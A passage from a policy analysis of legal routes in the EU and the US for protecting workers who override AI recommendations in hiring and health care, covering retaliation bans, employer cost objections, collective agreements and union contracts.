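Both claims are too general to settle much. The employers have a point on transparency, because the GDPR and the AI Act already contain duties to inform people, and enforcing these might achieve more than adding another. Some evidence suggests that the information doesn't always reach the people it is meant for. The European Parliament cites a survey in which more than half of employers and managers said they had informed staff about digital technologies at work, while fewer than half of employees said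 they had been informed by their employer. Only 18% of employees had received a detailed explanation. This could be a reason for new rules or for better enforcement of the existing ones.

The employers are wrong about reviewers. Even in Germany, which protects employees fairly well, no law clearly covered the bank recruiter's poor appraisal. The AI Act will not fill this gap in December 2027 unless courts interpret "authority" and "support" very broadly.

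An employer could accept this and still oppose the Quality Jobs Act, since a short clause is enough to close a gap of this size. That seems a reasonable objection to some of Parliament's other recommendations, but not to the clause itself, which is about as targeted as a complementary measure can be.

The two sides also disagree about old software. Bitkom's *Quality Jobs Act* (2026), a paper from Germany's digital industry association, warns that rules which don't distinguish by risk would cover shift-planning programs that companies have used for decades. Aloisi and De Stefano want to cover such programs because the AI Act may not. A planner who corrects an unfair rota could face retaliation whether the program is new or 20 years old, so the software's age hardly matters for a rule against retaliation. It matters much more for duties that apply to every system, such as risk assessments,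 and Bitkom's demand to distinguish by risk makes sense for those duties.

### Cost and uncertainty

BDA (2026) argues that new rules would fragment the law further and put economic gains at risk. It cites an estimate that generative AI could add up to €330 billion to GDP if companies used it on a large scale, and survey results in which 81% feared more legal restrictions and 76% were unsettled by unclear conditions. The European Parliament itself notes that 64% of small and medium-sized companies see regulatory obstacles or administrative burdens as their biggest problem.

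The two BDA percentages support somewhat different conclusions. Fear of restrictions is a reason not to add a new law, but a clear law can reduce uncertainty. At present, an employer that wants to include override rates in appraisals has to guess whether a regulator will later treat this as a breach of Article 26(2). A sentence in the law that forbids punishing individual overrides but allows employers to assess a reviewer's work over many cases would make the rules clearer, although some disputes about what counts as punishment would remain.

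The proposals also differ greatly in how much staff time they require. Suppose the logistics company currently lets its tool reject most applicants, and a new law requires a person to take every hiring decision. At the five minutes per application estimated earlier, reading 300 applications takes 25 hours per vacancy. A ban on punishing overrides adds no such reading time, but the company would need better evidence to act against a weak reviewer. It could get this by having a second person reread a tenth of the applications. At four minutes each, that takes two hours per vacancy, and the company would also learn how well its tool works.

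This calculation leaves out lawsuits. Some reviewers who deserve poor appraisals will claim they were marked down for overriding the AI, and even a company that wins has to pay lawyers and use managers' time. The burden would be greatest for a small firm with one recruiter and no HR department. Parliament wants the burden to reflect an employer's size and resources. Paperwork is easy to reduce for small firms, but a ban on retaliation is harder to scale down because their recruiters need the protection just as much.

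Some evidence counts against the claim that involving workers slows companies down. Aloisi and De Stefano mention an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. However, three firms are a small sample, and consulting workers differs from giving them a right to sue.

### What countries and unions can do already

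Nobody has to wait for the Commission to act, because Article 2(11) of the AI Act allows national laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers. Without that provision, a national law protecting reviewers might have conflicted with the Act's aim of uniform rules. Under its preamble, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them to. The Commission noted in its reply to Parliament that neither the AI Act nor the GDPR prevents more favourable rules for workers, Agence Europe reports.

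A national ban on punishing reviewers for overrides should fit within this permission, because the reviewers are workers and the ban concerns how an employer uses its system. The permission doesn't obviously extend to freelancers. It covers only employers' use of AI, so it wouldn't support a law forcing software companies to remove override counts from their products, but a country could reach the same result by forbidding employers to use those counts in appraisals.

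Twenty-three of the 27 member states missed the deadline for the Platform Work Directive. Most of them still have a law to finish, and they could extend the directive's protection of reviewers to all employers in the same bill. The other four would have to amend their existing laws.

The political mood may discourage this. In its work programme for 2027, the Commission plans a pact against "gold-plating", the practice of adding national requirements on top of EU minimum standards. Austria's Social Democrats in the European Parliament warn in a press release that closer scrutiny of such rules could lead to a race to the bottom on workers' rights (SPÖ, 2026). The pact can't repeal Article 2(11), but a government reluctant to annoy employers could use the pact as an excuse not to act.

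Collective agreements are faster. The German bank's works council can withhold its consent to a ranking tool that logs every recruiter's decisions until the bank agrees to protect overrides. For example, the agreement could prohibit the bank from lowering an appraisal because of overrides made in good faith, and allow it to assess accuracy only over at least 100 decisions, with the same standard for approvals. In Germany, an agreement between an employer and its works council binds the employer directly, so the recruiter could rely on it in a dispute over the €2,000 bonus.

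Such an agreement can also settle details that a statute would leave to the courts, including who rereads the cases and who may see the log. However, it protects nobody outside the company, and a council with limited bargaining power might give up the clause to save jobs.

### Override rights in American health care

In the United States, demands for override rights are more direct, particularly in health care. Senator Edward Markey has proposed a Right to Override Act, and nurses' unions can seek the same rights in contract negotiations.

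American reviewers have more reason to want explicit protection than German reviewers do. Most employees in the United States work "at will", which means that an employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal. If a statute only gave nurses the authority to override, a hospital could accept a nurse's override and still dismiss the nurse for it. The most important provisions in any such bill are those on retaliation, including whether they cover poor appraisals and worse shifts as well as dismissal.

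SB 1011, the Californian bill on critical infrastructure, offers workers weaker protection since it lost its ban on performance metrics. The bill still requires that workers' authority to override be "unimpeded", but an employer that sets a target like naviHealth's might argue that it complies because workers are allowed to miss the target.

An older Texas rule comes closer to protecting an override. The state's nursing law forbids retaliation against a nurse who refuses to do something that would violate the law or the nursing board's rules, provided the nurse gives that reason at the time. A nurse could probably rely on this to refuse to give a dangerous dose recommended by an AI system, but probably not to reject a recommended discharge date that merely seems three days too early, because following that recommendation might be unwise without being a violation. Most of reviewers' doubts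 about recommendations are presumably like the one about the discharge date.

A union contract can both limit dismissals and give nurses the right to override AI recommendations. Private hospitals in the US have to bargain with a recognised union over discipline and other working conditions, and most union contracts allow dismissal only for "just cause". The hospital generally has to prove that cause to an arbitrator, who can order it to reinstate the nurse and pay lost wages. If the contract also states that nurses may depart from an AI recommendation when their professional judgement requires it, the hospital can hardly present an honest override as misconduct. However, only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, which limits how many people this approach can protect.

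### Coverage and enforceability

The proposals that would cover the most people are the furthest from being enforceable.

| Route | Who it covers or could cover | Protection for overriding | How a reviewer could enforce it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | People who oversee high-risk systems | Authority, but no explicit ban on punishment | Complaint to a regulator | Applies to hiring tools from December 2027 |
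| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(2) | Reviewers at platforms | Explicit ban | National courts | Four countries met the deadline |
| Parliament's resolution | All workers in the EU | Authority, with protection only for "exercising their rights" | Not enforceable | Request to the Commission |
| Quality Jobs Act | Possibly all workers in the EU | Unknown | Depends on its legal form | No proposal yet |
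| National law under Article 2(11) | All workers in one country | Whatever the law provides | National courts | Possible now |
| European collective agreement | One company or sector | Whatever the parties agree | National courts or a dispute procedure | Possible now |
| American statute | Depends on the bill | Depends on its wording on retaliation | Courts or an agency | Bills at state and federal level |
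| American union contract | Unionised staff | Whatever the parties agree, usually with just cause | Arbitration | Possible now |

For the bank recruiter, a works council agreement is the best option because it could be in force before the next appraisal. The recruiter at the logistics company may have no works council, and would then need a statute, because a company that doesn't have to negotiate has little reason to give up a convenient way of appraising its staff.

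A government that wanted a national law could use it to protect both workers within a year or two. The law would not cover a reviewer abroad who checks applications for the same company, just as the reviewer in Kraków who handles Lisbon's couriers depends on Polish law. Only an EU directive could give all these workers the same minimum protection, and collective agreements could then add details on caseloads, logs and appraisals.
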